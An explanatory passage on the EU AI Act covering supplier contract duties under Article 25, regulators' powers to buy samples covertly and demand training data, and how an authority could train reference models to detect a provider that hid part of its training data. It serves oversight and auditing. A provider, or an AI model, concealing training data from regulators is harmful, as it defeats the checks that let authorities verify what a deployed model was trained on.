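Under the amended Article 25, a provider that buys its model from someone else must agree in writing with the supplier on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Authorities can fine them if they do not. The article doesn't mention training data, so a careful buyer should cover it in the contract. The duty doesn't apply to people who release components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

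Regulators have more power than a buyer. The EU's general market surveillance law already lets them acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, which is close to Berta and colleagues' mystery order. It is less clear whether a model trained to order would count as such a sample, because nobody puts it on the market.

Regulators can also demand the training data of a high-risk system under Article 74 of the Act. A dishonest provider might hand over a copy without the cats, but the authority could train its own reference models on that copy and compare them with the model in use. Berta and colleagues say their method does not suit services built on a provider's private data, because the authority cannot create the reference pool. Access to the data would remove that obstacle if the authority also obtained the training instructions and had the resources to repeat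 the training many times.
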